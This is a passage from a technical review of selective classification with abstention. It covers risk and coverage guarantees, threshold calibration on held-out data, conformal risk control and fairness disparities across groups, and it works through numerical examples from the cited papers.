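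$$s = 4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln(2em/d) + \ln(8/\delta)\right)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. It is large enough that, with high probability, the best hypothesis in the class survives. The classifier then has the same selective risk as that best hypothesis would have on the same answered inputs. This promise is much weaker than zero errors. If 10% of labels are random mistakes, the best hypothesis is wrong on 10% of cases, and so is the selective classifier.

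The margin also greatly reduces coverage. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so with four cases and $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives a margin above 8. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the method keeps every threshold and answers nothing. With 10,000 evenly spread cases, the margin is 0.23. If the true threshold is 0.6 and the labels all happen to be correct, the method keeps thresholds from about 0.37 to 0.83 and withholds about 45% of its answers, while the earlier rule would withhold about 0.02%. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the method withholds about 57%.

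El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee for coverage is $\phi(g) \geq 1 - B\theta(2s)^\beta$. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how fast the region of disagreement grows as the method keeps hypotheses further from the best one. It is 2 for thresholds, because a threshold can lie on either side of the best one. The constants $B$ and $\beta$ describe the noise, and both are 1 without noise. For the 10,000 perfect labels, this guarantees coverage of only about 10%, compared with 55% from the direct calculation. The withheld share shrinks as the sample grows, but at best roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, compared with $1/m$ for a finite class without noise.

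The method is also hard to compute, because finding the hypothesis with the lowest training error is intractable for many classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore rank inputs by a disbelief index. For each input, they retrain the classifier while forcing it to give that input the opposite label, and record how much the training error rises. In the original four-point example, forcing either label at 0.5 adds no training error, so the rule should abstain. Forcing "negative" at 0.8 misclassifies the case at 0.7, and forcing it at 0.95 misclassifies two cases, so the index is higher at these inputs.

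They approximated this index with linear support vector machines on six medical datasets, training on 100 cases and testing on 200 others in each of 500 runs. The index gave lower test error than distance from the decision boundary on five datasets and tied on the sixth. On Pima, a diabetes dataset, the distance method never brought the error below 8%, however often it abstained, while the index's error fell steadily to zero. The theorem does not cover the approximate version of the index used in these tests.

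### A classifier and a rule with a price for abstaining

Both rules above require unanimity among hypotheses. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), instead choose a classifier $f$ from one class $\mathcal F$ and an abstention rule $g$ from another class $\mathcal G$, and judge the pair by its total cost. With Chow's price $c$ for an abstention, the loss on one case is

$$L(f,g,x,y) = \mathbf 1\{f(x)\neq y\}\,g(x) + c\,(1-g(x)).$$

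This is the same accounting as in the hospital example. Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair satisfies

$$\mathbb E[L] \;\leq\; \hat{\mathbb E}[L] + \mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F) + (1+c)\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal G) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average loss on the training sample. The next two contain the Rademacher complexity of each class, which measures how closely its best member can match labels assigned by coin tosses. A class that can match any coin tosses can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so its training loss is a poor predictor of its loss on new cases. The last term allows for the chance that the sample is unusual.

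A standard estimate of the complexity of a finite class with $N$ members is $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$. With 10,000 cases, $c = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 candidates in each class, the three added terms are 0.037, 0.045 and 0.012, so the expected cost exceeds the training cost by at most 0.094. With a million candidate abstention rules instead of 1,000, the middle term rises to 0.063, and bringing it back to 0.045 takes twice as many cases. A larger class may contain a better rule, but it also contains more rules that do well on the sample by chance.

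Because the bound holds for all pairs at once, it covers whichever pair the training procedure picks. But it limits only the combined loss from errors and abstentions, which can be the same for very different rules. At $c = 0.2$, a system could have a loss of 0.1 per case by answering everything and being wrong 10% of the time, or by answering half the cases and never being wrong. A hospital that has to assign staff to the withheld cases would need a separate guarantee for coverage.

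A separately learned abstention rule can help even when the classifier already has a confidence score. Cortes and colleagues show that a limited classifier can be most confident where it is least reliable. Suppose a patient is healthy below some laboratory value and ill above it, but extremely low readings come from a faulty instrument and are unrelated to the patient's health. A linear classifier puts its boundary at the right value, and its score grows with distance from that boundary, so it is very confident about the faulty readings. A confidence threshold would withhold answers near the boundary first, while a separately learned rule could withhold them for readings below a certain value.

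They tested the idea on seven small datasets. At $c = 0.25$, the jointly learned rule had a lower test loss than a confidence-based method on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. When they adjusted the confidence threshold so that both methods abstained equally often, the jointly learned rule still had a lower error rate on the cases it answered, at 3.0% against 13.5% on the skin dataset and 9.2% against 18.6% on the cod dataset.

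Two of the other results need more caution. On the liver dataset, the jointly learned rule withheld 98% of its answers and had a loss of 0.248, compared with 0.25 for never answering. On the Australian credit dataset, the confidence method's error rate on the cases it answers rises from 8.1% to 34.9% when it withholds 17.2% of answers instead of 13.6%. Errors per 100 total cases would then rise from about 7 to 29. Withholding more answers from the same classifier cannot add errors, so either the classifier changed or the figure is wrong.

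The complexity of the abstention rule can matter more than that of the classifier. *Boosting with Abstention*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, applies the same model to ensembles, which combine many simple classifiers and abstention rules. For the exponential training loss, the bound multiplies the classifier's complexity by 2 and the rule's by $2 + 4\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$, then scales both by the same margin. A complex rule therefore weakens the guarantee more when $c$, the penalty for abstaining, is small. The rule's factor is 10 at $c = 0.2$ and about 19 at $c = 0.05$.

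### Does minimising the training loss minimise the cost?

Training usually can't minimise $L$ directly, because the loss jumps between fixed values, which makes finding the best pair intractable for most hypothesis classes. Training therefore minimises a smoother surrogate loss (unrelated to FAN's surrogate models). A surrogate loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives $L$ to its minimum.

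Cortes and colleagues found consistent surrogate losses for two labels. Extending them to more labels proved difficult, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) explain why in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*. If two inputs have label probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the best answer is wrong 40% of the time on both, so Chow's rule treats them alike. Many common losses have different values on the two inputs because they also depend on how the remaining 40% is divided. Mao and colleagues prove that the natural extension of the two-label method can't have a useful consistency bound if it uses such a loss.

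Mao and colleagues identify three losses that avoid the problem, and give bounds that account for the classes of functions from which the classifier and the rule are chosen. For one of them, a margin loss, if the surrogate loss is within a small $t$ of its lowest possible value, the real loss is within $2\sqrt t$ of its own lowest value. This bound holds when the classes contain all functions, and narrower classes add correction terms. Using it to guarantee a real loss within 0.01 of the lowest therefore requires a surrogate loss within 0.000025 of its lowest. They acknowledge that all three losses may be difficult to optimise with neural networks.

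Their two-stage alternative first trains a classifier with a standard loss such as cross-entropy, then keeps it fixed while training an abstention rule on whether its answers are right. They also prove a consistency bound for this method, in which the errors of the two stages add up. On three image datasets, the two-stage method did better than leading methods that treat abstention as an extra label, and the single-stage method roughly matched them.

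Consistency relates two expected losses on the true distribution and does not account for sample size, so a separate generalisation bound is needed to show that a low training loss will persist on new cases. The two-stage method also has a practical difficulty. If a large network classifies every training case correctly, an abstention rule trained on the same cases would learn always to answer.

### Learning from the classifier's own mistakes

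*Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows how many cases it takes to learn an abstention rule from a classifier's mistakes when the data fall into two kinds of region. Labels mostly follow a true rule in informative regions and are closer to random in uninformative ones. The training data don't show which kind of region a case belongs to, so the learning algorithm has to infer it from where the classifier fails.

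Their loss is $\beta$ for a wrong answer, 1 for withholding an answer that would have been right, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier is wrong with probability $p$ on some input, the expected loss is $\beta p$ for answering and $1-p$ for withholding. Answering has the lower expected loss when $p < 1/(1+\beta)$, so their usual choice of $\beta = 3$ puts the threshold at 25%, the same as Chow's rule with $c = 0.25$.

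A gap parameter $\lambda$ keeps the two regions apart. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the true rule disagrees with at most 12.5% of labels in informative regions and at least 37.5% in uninformative ones, with nothing in between. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learned rule's expected loss is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, once the number of cases reaches

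$$n \;\geq\; \max\left\{\frac{32\beta^2\ln(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\lambda\varepsilon},\; \frac{24\beta\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

For 1,000 candidates in each class, $\lambda = 0.25$, $\beta = 3$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 228,000 cases. In its simplest form, the theorem also requires a classifier that differs from the true rule on at most $\varepsilon/(8\beta)$ of inputs, here about 0.2%. An alternative condition applies only to the informative regions, which helps when labels elsewhere are purely random and no rule for them can be learned.

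Still, halving $\varepsilon$ only doubles the required sample, whereas halving the allowance for sampling error in the general bound of Cortes and colleagues quadruples it. The improvement comes from the assumed gap in error rates, since it takes far fewer cases to tell whether a classifier is wrong 12.5% or 37.5% of the time than whether it is wrong 24% or 26% of the time. Real data often lack such a gap because they contain many cases near the threshold. The theorem also assumes that the correct division into regions is one of the candidate rules.

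### Do trained abstention outputs beat plain confidence?

Several popular methods build abstention into a neural network. SelectiveNet (2019) adds an output that selects which inputs to answer, and its training loss controls coverage. Deep Gamblers (2019) adds an abstention option to the ordinary labels and trains the network with a loss modelled on a gambler who may keep part of the stake. Self-Adaptive Training (2020) also adds an abstention output and replaces the training labels with a running average that includes the network's own predictions. Plain confidence is an ordinary network's highest output probability, and using it to abstain requires no change to the network or its training.

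Zhang and colleagues compared all four on image sets they had built to include uninformative cases. One test mixed reliably labeled clothing pictures with handwritten digits whose labels were noisier or purely random. The other used house numbers, with the digits 5 to 9 as the uninformative part. They measured how well each score ranked informative test images above uninformative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The results below are for the smallest gap ($\lambda = 0.1$), averaged over three runs.

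| Test | Share of training data | Confidence | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits | 100% | 0.915 | 0.599 | 0.985 | 0.550 |
| Clothing and digits | 25% | 0.866 | 0.507 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| House numbers | 100% | 0.955 | 0.641 | 0.736 | 0.952 |
| House numbers | 25% | 0.883 | 0.784 | 0.567 | 0.795 |

SelectiveNet did worse than plain confidence in all 28 reported settings. Deep Gamblers did better than confidence in 6, tied in 7 and did worse in 15. Self-Adaptive Training did better in 2. The trained outputs were also less dependable, with Deep Gamblers scoring best of the four methods in the first row and worst in the last.

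Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate selector on the classifier's mistakes, beat confidence in 15 settings, tied in 9 and lost in 4. So a learned rule can improve on confidence, at least when the data have the structure it was designed to find. But Zhang and colleagues planted that structure, and they mostly used the rival methods' published settings, which may not suit these tasks. In these tests, they also scored the ranking of planted regions rather than selective risk on ordinary data.

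Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, examined the reported success of the trained methods on standard image datasets. They kept the networks that those methods produced, but ignored the abstention outputs and ranked inputs by the networks' ordinary classification scores. The results improved, and the researchers concluded that the special training had produced better classifiers, not better ways of choosing when to abstain.

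A year later, the benchmark by Pugnana, Perini and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no overall winner. Someone who wants to try a trained abstention output can therefore first check, with little extra work, whether it ranks held-out cases any better than the same network's ordinary confidence does.

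## What does a threshold set on held-out data guarantee?

A system that uses a confidence score to decide when to abstain needs a threshold the score must reach before it answers. If the classifier and its score are fixed, only the threshold has to be learned, which is much easier than learning a whole abstention rule. Unrestricted rules can split ten held-out cases into answered and withheld ones in 1,024 ways, but thresholds can split them in only eleven, because they always withhold the least confident cases first. This leaves far fewer rules that could look good on the sample by luck.

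The calculation also doesn't depend on how complex the classifier is, because the held-out cases played no part in its training. At a threshold fixed in advance, each answered case is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with some unknown probability, whether the classifier is a straight line or a network with millions of parameters. A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it lowers coverage because the threshold has to be higher to keep the errors out.

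### Five errors in 500 answers

Suppose the system answers 500 held-out cases at a threshold fixed in advance, and 5 of the answers are wrong. The observed selective risk is 1%, but the true risk may be higher. If it were 2%, a sample of 500 would contain five or fewer errors 6.5% of the time, and if it were 2.5%, only 1.4% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this probability is exactly 5%, which here is about 2.1%. In general, for $k$ errors among $n$ answered cases and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the $b$ that solves

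$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

Statisticians call this inverting the binomial tail. As *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes, $b$ is also the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta$(k+1,\,n-k)$ distribution, so a spreadsheet can compute it. This bound is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose formula that gives 6.5% for the same data.

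Showing that the risk is low takes a lot of held-out data. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, a user needs at least 299 answered cases with no errors.

The 95% refers to the draw of the held-out sample. If a hundred hospitals each drew their own sample and calculated a bound, we would expect at most about five to get a bound below their true risk. Those hospitals couldn't know their bound was wrong, and it would stay wrong as long as they used that threshold.

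### Searching for the threshold

Users rarely know in advance which threshold they want. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that searches for the lowest threshold that meets a target risk. With 1,000 held-out cases, a target of 3% and 95% confidence, it might run like this:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle, so that the system answers the 500 most confident cases.
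2. Compute the upper bound at that threshold. The search takes ten steps ($\log_2 1000$, rounded up), so each bound may use only a tenth of the 5% failure probability. With 5 errors, the bound is 2.8%.
3. Since 2.8% is below the target, lower the threshold to answer 750 cases. If 15 of those answers are wrong, the bound is 3.7%, which is too high, so raise the threshold to answer 625.
4. Keep halving the remaining range. After ten steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

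The last threshold may itself have failed the test, so the user should check the returned bound against the target.

The division by ten is necessary because every extra threshold is another chance to be fooled. If ten uncorrected bounds were independent, the probability that at least one was too low could reach 40%. Bounds from the same sample overlap a great deal, which reduces this probability, but splitting the 5% equally keeps the total below 5% however much they overlap. For 5 errors in 500 answers, the cost is as follows:

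| Thresholds tried | Failure probability for each | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.0% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch seems to have a gap. It treats the ten thresholds as fixed in advance, but the search picks each one based on the errors at the previous ones, so it could end up at almost any of the 1,000 possible thresholds. A cautious user could correct for all 1,000 and accept the 4.0% figure. In their experiments, the error rate on separate test images still stayed below the bound in all 38 reported settings.

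Their best-known result is on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used about 25,000 held-out images to set the threshold for a ResNet-50 network, and required the guarantee to hold with 99.9% confidence. With top-5 error guaranteed to be at most 2%, the network answered 59% of test images and had an actual error of 1.9% on those. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the true category is not among the network's five best guesses. When only the best guess counted, the network answered 26% of images under the same 2% guarantee.

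Geifman and El-Yaniv confusingly call the data for this search a "training set", though the images came from ImageNet's validation set and the network had not trained on them. The method would fail on the network's real training data. If the network already got those cases right, the search would set a threshold at which it answers everything, just as an abstention rule trained on such cases would learn to always answer. With 10,000 such cases, even the uncorrected bound on the error rate would be 0.03%, though the network might be wrong on 10% of new cases. The coin-toss calculation doesn't apply here because the network was trained to get these particular cases right.

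Using held-out data to adjust the network or choose between confidence scores reduces their value in the same way. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore split the data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second to list candidate thresholds, and use the third only once, to compute the bounds.

### High probability or only on average

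*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the target. The user may adopt a threshold only if they can reject this hypothesis. With a target of 2.5%, 5 errors in 500 answers give a p-value of 1.4%, which is the probability of 5 or fewer errors if the true risk were exactly 2.5%. That is low enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the user tests only this threshold. If the user tests ten and splits the 5% equally among them, each needs a p-value below 0.5%, so this one fails.

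Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the loss. The user tests each threshold at the full 5% level, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can be adopted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%, however many thresholds come after it. The user must choose the order before looking at the held-out data.

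The starting threshold also matters, because a very strict one leaves too few answers to prove that the target is met. At a target of 2.5%, the test needs at least 119 answered cases even if every answer is correct, so a sequence that starts with fewer would stop immediately. In their ImageNet test, which had a looser target of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped thresholds that left fewer than 25 answers.

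Learn then Test can control many kinds of risk, including several at once. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, it guarantees that the target is met with high probability over the draw of the held-out sample.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with a weaker guarantee. The method keeps the expected loss on a new case below the target, but only when averaged over possible held-out samples. Suppose a hundred hospitals use a target of 2%. With Learn then Test at 95% confidence, we would expect no more than about five to have a true risk above 2%. With conformal risk control, forty could, as long as the others were far enough below 2% to keep the average down.

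In return, it needs a smaller safety margin. The method counts the losses on the held-out cases, adds one for the new case as if it were certain to go wrong, and picks the lowest threshold at which the total divided by $n+1$ is at most the target. With 1,000 held-out cases and a target of 1%, this permits up to 9 wrong answers among the held-out cases.

But those 9 errors are measured as a share of all cases received, while selective risk is the share of answers that are wrong. If the system answers only 100 of the 1,000 cases and gets 9 wrong, its errors are 0.9% of all cases, which meets the 1% target, but its selective risk is 9%. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend measuring errors as a share of all cases when total harm has a fixed limit, and using selective risk when each answer has to be reliable.

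Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to selective risk, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and selective risk can rise. If one of ten answers is wrong and a stricter threshold withholds three of the right ones, the risk rises from 10% to 14%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

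*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two repairs. The first replaces each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the guarantee for finite samples, but it is useless for selective risk. The usual way to put selective risk in the required form is to use Chow's loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and the target $\alpha$ for an abstention. The average loss is then at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is. After the repair, a right answer also has a loss of $\alpha$, because some stricter threshold would withhold it. Every case now has a loss of at least $\alpha$, which leaves no room for the extra loss that the method adds, so no threshold passes and the system never answers. The second repair adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss, but its guarantee holds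 only in the limit as the sample grows.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that an average guarantee is still possible if the chosen threshold is stable, meaning that removing one held-out case changes the resulting losses very little. The user tightens the target by an amount that reflects the instability. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative, as expected given its stronger guarantee. The correction is estimated by resampling the held-out data, and Angelopoulos acknowledges that nobody has yet proved this estimate reliable.

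Bai and Jin's method controls either of their two measures on average, for finite samples, without having to bound the risk at every threshold at once. For selective risk, it limits the expected share of errors among the answers in a whole batch of new cases, counting that share as zero if the batch has no answers.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, study systems that either abstain or return a short list of possible labels. They note that if only the held-out cases determine the threshold, the held-out and new cases that pass it are no longer statistically interchangeable. One version of their method therefore includes the new case when it sets the threshold, which gives an exact guarantee on average but requires a new calculation for every case. Another version reuses one threshold, which takes less computation, and gives a high-probability guarantee.

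The formula shows whether a guarantee holds with high probability or on average, because only a high-probability guarantee includes a $\delta$ in addition to the target. The method's name is not a reliable guide. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, for example, attributes a high-probability guarantee to conformal risk control, although the guarantee it describes is of the Learn then Test kind.

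### Keeping within an abstention budget

A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers may care more about the number of withheld cases than about the error rate. Coverage, the share of cases that aren't withheld, is easier to control because measuring it doesn't require labels. Pugnana and colleagues describe the usual method, which sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the held-out confidence scores if the budget is to withhold 20% of cases.

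A threshold set at the 200th lowest of 1,000 held-out scores will exceed the 20% budget on new cases about half the time. If no scores are tied, the true abstention rate at that threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around 20%. To be 95% sure of staying within 20%, the hospital should use the 179th lowest score instead. This limits only the long-run rate. The number of withheld cases also varies by chance from week to week, so in a week with 1,000 new cases, the system still has about a 10% chance of withholding more than 200.

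Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, build the same kind of margin into a complete learning method. They estimate the probability of each label from labelled cases, then use $m$ unlabelled cases to decide how wide the abstention region around a probability of one half can be. Their rule meets the budget with high probability, while an earlier rule by Denis and Hebiri met it only asymptotically. But the margin in their theorem is $\sqrt{72\ln(4m)/m}$, which is 28 percentage points for 10,000 unlabelled cases, more than the hospital's entire budget. The margin is this large partly because it covers every possible threshold at once with 99.99% probability. For a practical system, the direct calculation above is more useful.

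Yu and Liu's certificate combines an upper bound on selective risk with a lower bound on coverage, and their algorithm returns "infeasible" if it can't certify any threshold for both. On one set of everyday photographs, their method certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality did. On another image dataset, the simpler bound did better.

### What the guarantee leaves out

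All of these guarantees concern averages. An average risk of 1% among 500 answered patients could mean that everyone has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, or that 450 have no risk and 50 have a 10% risk. Both cases give five expected errors, so a patient learns very little from the average about the chance that their own answer is wrong.

If those 50 patients all belong to one ethnic group, the system is ten times as unreliable for that group as the overall figure suggests, even though the guarantee still holds. A bound for each group requires enough labelled cases from that group.

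The guarantees also depend on how the data arise. Conformal methods assume that the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The binomial bound requires a slightly stronger assumption, that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Five hundred scans of 50 patients aren't independent, because a model's predictions on scans of the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

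The assumption also fails if a hospital sets its threshold in summer and keeps it through an influenza outbreak. The 2.1% bound came from summer patients, so it doesn't apply to the error rate among winter patients. Some methods can restore a guarantee by reweighting the held-out cases, but only for certain kinds of shift and with additional information about the new cases.

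## Does fairness on the training sample carry over to new people?

A threshold can meet its guarantee on average risk and still make the answers for one group less accurate than without abstention. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* by withholding the classifier's least confident predictions on five datasets. Average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups widened, and some groups' accuracy fell.

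### When a group's errors are confident

This can happen when a network relies on a clue that usually accompanies the label. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and nearly all the water birds in its training pictures are in front of water. The network learns to use the background, so it will confidently call a water bird in a forest a land bird. Here is an invented test on 1,000 pictures, with one threshold for all of them:

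| | Usual background | Unusual background | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Predictions withheld | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Errors among those withheld | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 98.8% | 30% | 93.7% |

The threshold withheld 40 predictions in the smaller group, 22 of which were right. It removed more right answers than wrong ones because the model was confident in most of its errors on this group.

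Jones and colleagues analyse this with the margin, which is the network's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ withholds every prediction with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If the margins in a group follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio of right to wrong predictions at confidence $m$ is

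$$e^{2\mu m/\sigma^2}.$$

When $\mu$ is positive, more than half of the group's predictions are right and the ratio grows with confidence, so every stricter threshold raises accuracy. When $\mu$ is negative, every stricter threshold lowers it. Jones and colleagues prove this for a wider family of symmetric curves. The table applies the normal curve to four groups, with a threshold of one standard deviation:

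| Accuracy without abstention | Share answered | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 47% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 33% | 68.4% |
| 40% | 33% | 31.6% |

The accuracy gap between the 80% and 60% groups grows from 20 points to about 25, although both groups improve. The gap between the 95% and 60% groups shrinks slightly, from 35 points to 31, but the 60% group's error rate goes from 8 times the 95% group's to more than 50 times. The less accurate groups also get far fewer answers.

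Since the outcome depends so much on accuracy before abstention, Jones and colleagues tried changing the classifier. They used distributionally robust training, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Without abstention, the networks had similar accuracy across groups, and abstaining then raised accuracy in every group. It is therefore worth checking each group's accuracy before setting a threshold, but a sample may be too small to show whether two groups really have similar accuracy.

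### How much a small group's sample can show

Suppose a lender checks 900 answered cases from one group and 100 from another, and finds that 5% of the answers are wrong in each group. The 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.6% in the larger group and from 1.6% to 11.3% in the smaller one. The equal observed rates are therefore weak evidence that the true rates are equal. If the smaller group's true error rate were 10%, a sample of 100 would still contain five or fewer errors about 6% of the time.

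The estimated difference between the groups is zero, give or take 4.5 percentage points. To narrow that margin to one point either way, the lender needs about 3,650 answered and labelled cases from each group. If the smaller group provides a tenth of the answered cases, the lender would have to label about 36,500 cases in total, unless it samples that group more heavily.

Subdividing the groups makes the problem worse. Two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups make 40 subgroups, so 1,000 answered cases leave 25 for each if they are spread evenly. One error among 25 answers gives an interval from 0.1% to 20.4%. Even if the true error rate were 5% in every subgroup, about 11 of the 40 would show no errors, and there is a 75% chance that at least one would show an error rate of 16% or more. A lender who looked only at the sample might change the rule to help a subgroup whose high error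 rate was due to chance.

Minorities are more likely to be in such small subgroups. O'Neill and Costello sorted the 45,222 people in their version of Adult by ten coarse features, such as sex, age band and type of work. This gave 1,376 combinations, most with fewer than ten people. Combinations of 25 people or fewer contained 37% of the non-white people, compared with 9% of the white people.

The intervals above apply even to held-out data. Disparity measured on training data is less reliable still, as with FAN's baseline on Adult.

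### Equal acceptance rates from unlabelled data

Unlike error rates, acceptance rates can be measured without labels. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen use this to prove a fairness guarantee for new people. The user sets the coverage of each group, and the method looks for the rule with the lowest selective risk that has this coverage and accepts the same share of answered people in every group.

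Let $\eta$ be the probability that a person's true label is positive, given their features and group. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that, for each group $s$, the best rule has a centre $t_s$ and a half-width $w_s$:

- It accepts if $\eta > t_s + w_s$.
- It rejects if $\eta < t_s - w_s$.
- It abstains in between.

Chow's rule for two labels has the same form, but its centre is 0.5 for everyone. The fairness requirement moves the groups' centres apart. With a half-width of 0.2, a group centred on 0.5 gets no answer between 0.3 and 0.7, and a group centred on 0.4 gets none between 0.2 and 0.6. A person with a probability of 0.65 would be accepted in the second group but get no answer in the first. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing each new person's group.

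$\eta$ is unknown, so the method uses any existing classifier to estimate it for a new set of people without labels. For any choice of centres and widths, counting the people above, within and below each strip gives each group's coverage and acceptance rate. A linear program then finds the centres and widths that meet both requirements at the lowest estimated risk.

Let $K$ be the number of groups, $n_s$ the number of unlabelled people from group $s$, $p_s$ that group's share of the population, $\alpha_s$ its chosen coverage and $\bar\alpha$ the overall coverage. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each group's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by at most

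$$\frac{6}{\alpha_s}u_{n_s} + \frac{6}{\bar\alpha}\sum_{r=1}^{K} p_r u_{n_r}, \qquad u_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2}{n}.$$

(Both rates are calculated over answered people.) Coverage has a tighter bound, which is $u_{n_s}$ with $\delta$ halved. For two groups, 80% coverage and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are as follows:

| Unlabelled people per group | Coverage is within | Acceptance rate is within |
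|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 points | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 34 points |
| 100,000 | 0.8 points | 11 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 3.4 points |

The bounds are very conservative because they hold for every classifier and every distribution. They also show why Schreuder and Chzhen recommend collecting equal numbers from each group. If a group makes up a tenth of the population and provides 1,000 of 10,000 unlabelled people, its acceptance rate is only guaranteed to be within 77 percentage points of the overall rate. Collecting 5,000 people from each group narrows this to 48 points.

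Schreuder and Chzhen trained the classifier on 60% of each dataset, fitted the rule on another 20% without labels, and measured the results on the last 20%. On Adult, the rule met both requirements closely with logistic regression as the classifier. With a random forest, coverage missed its target at some settings, because a forest gives many people the same score and no threshold can separate them. Adding tiny random noise to the scores solved this. Results varied more on a German credit dataset, where the 20% used for fitting was only 200 people.

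The guarantee for selective risk is weaker. The excess over the best possible rule is at most $\frac{3}{\bar\alpha}\,\mathbb E|\eta - \hat\eta|$ plus a sampling term, where $\hat\eta$ is the classifier's estimate. If the estimates are off by 0.05 on average and coverage is 80%, the first term is 0.19, and adding more unlabelled people will not reduce it. For example, if a classifier gives people random scores, the method can still give every group the right coverage and the same acceptance rate, but its decisions will be no better than chance. This happens because acceptance rates depend only on who gets which decision, while accuracy also depends on the labels, which the fitting step never uses.

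The fairness guarantee assumes that future members of each group come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. A pure concept shift would affect only accuracy, not coverage or acceptance rates, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. Covariate shift could change coverage, acceptance rates and accuracy. Schreuder and Chzhen's experiments don't include either kind of shift.

### Which people count

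Schreuder and Chzhen calculate acceptance rates over answered people, while Yin and colleagues calculate them over everybody. The choice can decide whether there appears to be a disparity at all, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Answered | 900 | 600 | |
| Accepted by the system | 450 | 300 | |
| Acceptance rate among answered applicants | 50% | 50% | 0 |
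| Acceptance rate among all applicants | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Final rate if reviewers accept half the rest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Final rate if reviewers accept a fifth of the rest | 47% | 38% | 9 points |

Counting only the applicants the model decides on ignores what happens to the others. Including everyone treats a withheld decision as a refusal, which is reasonable if the applicant needs the money this week, but not if a reviewer reads the file an hour later. Applicants care most about the final rates, but calculating them requires data on the reviewers' decisions.

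When coverage is the same in both groups, equal acceptance rates among answered applicants imply equal rates among all applicants. Schreuder and Chzhen set equal coverage in their experiments, so the choice between the two rates made little difference there. But their method allows unequal coverage, and they suggest a user might want more human review for a disadvantaged group. They warn that this only works if the reviewers are accurate and fair.

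### A score that means the same in every group

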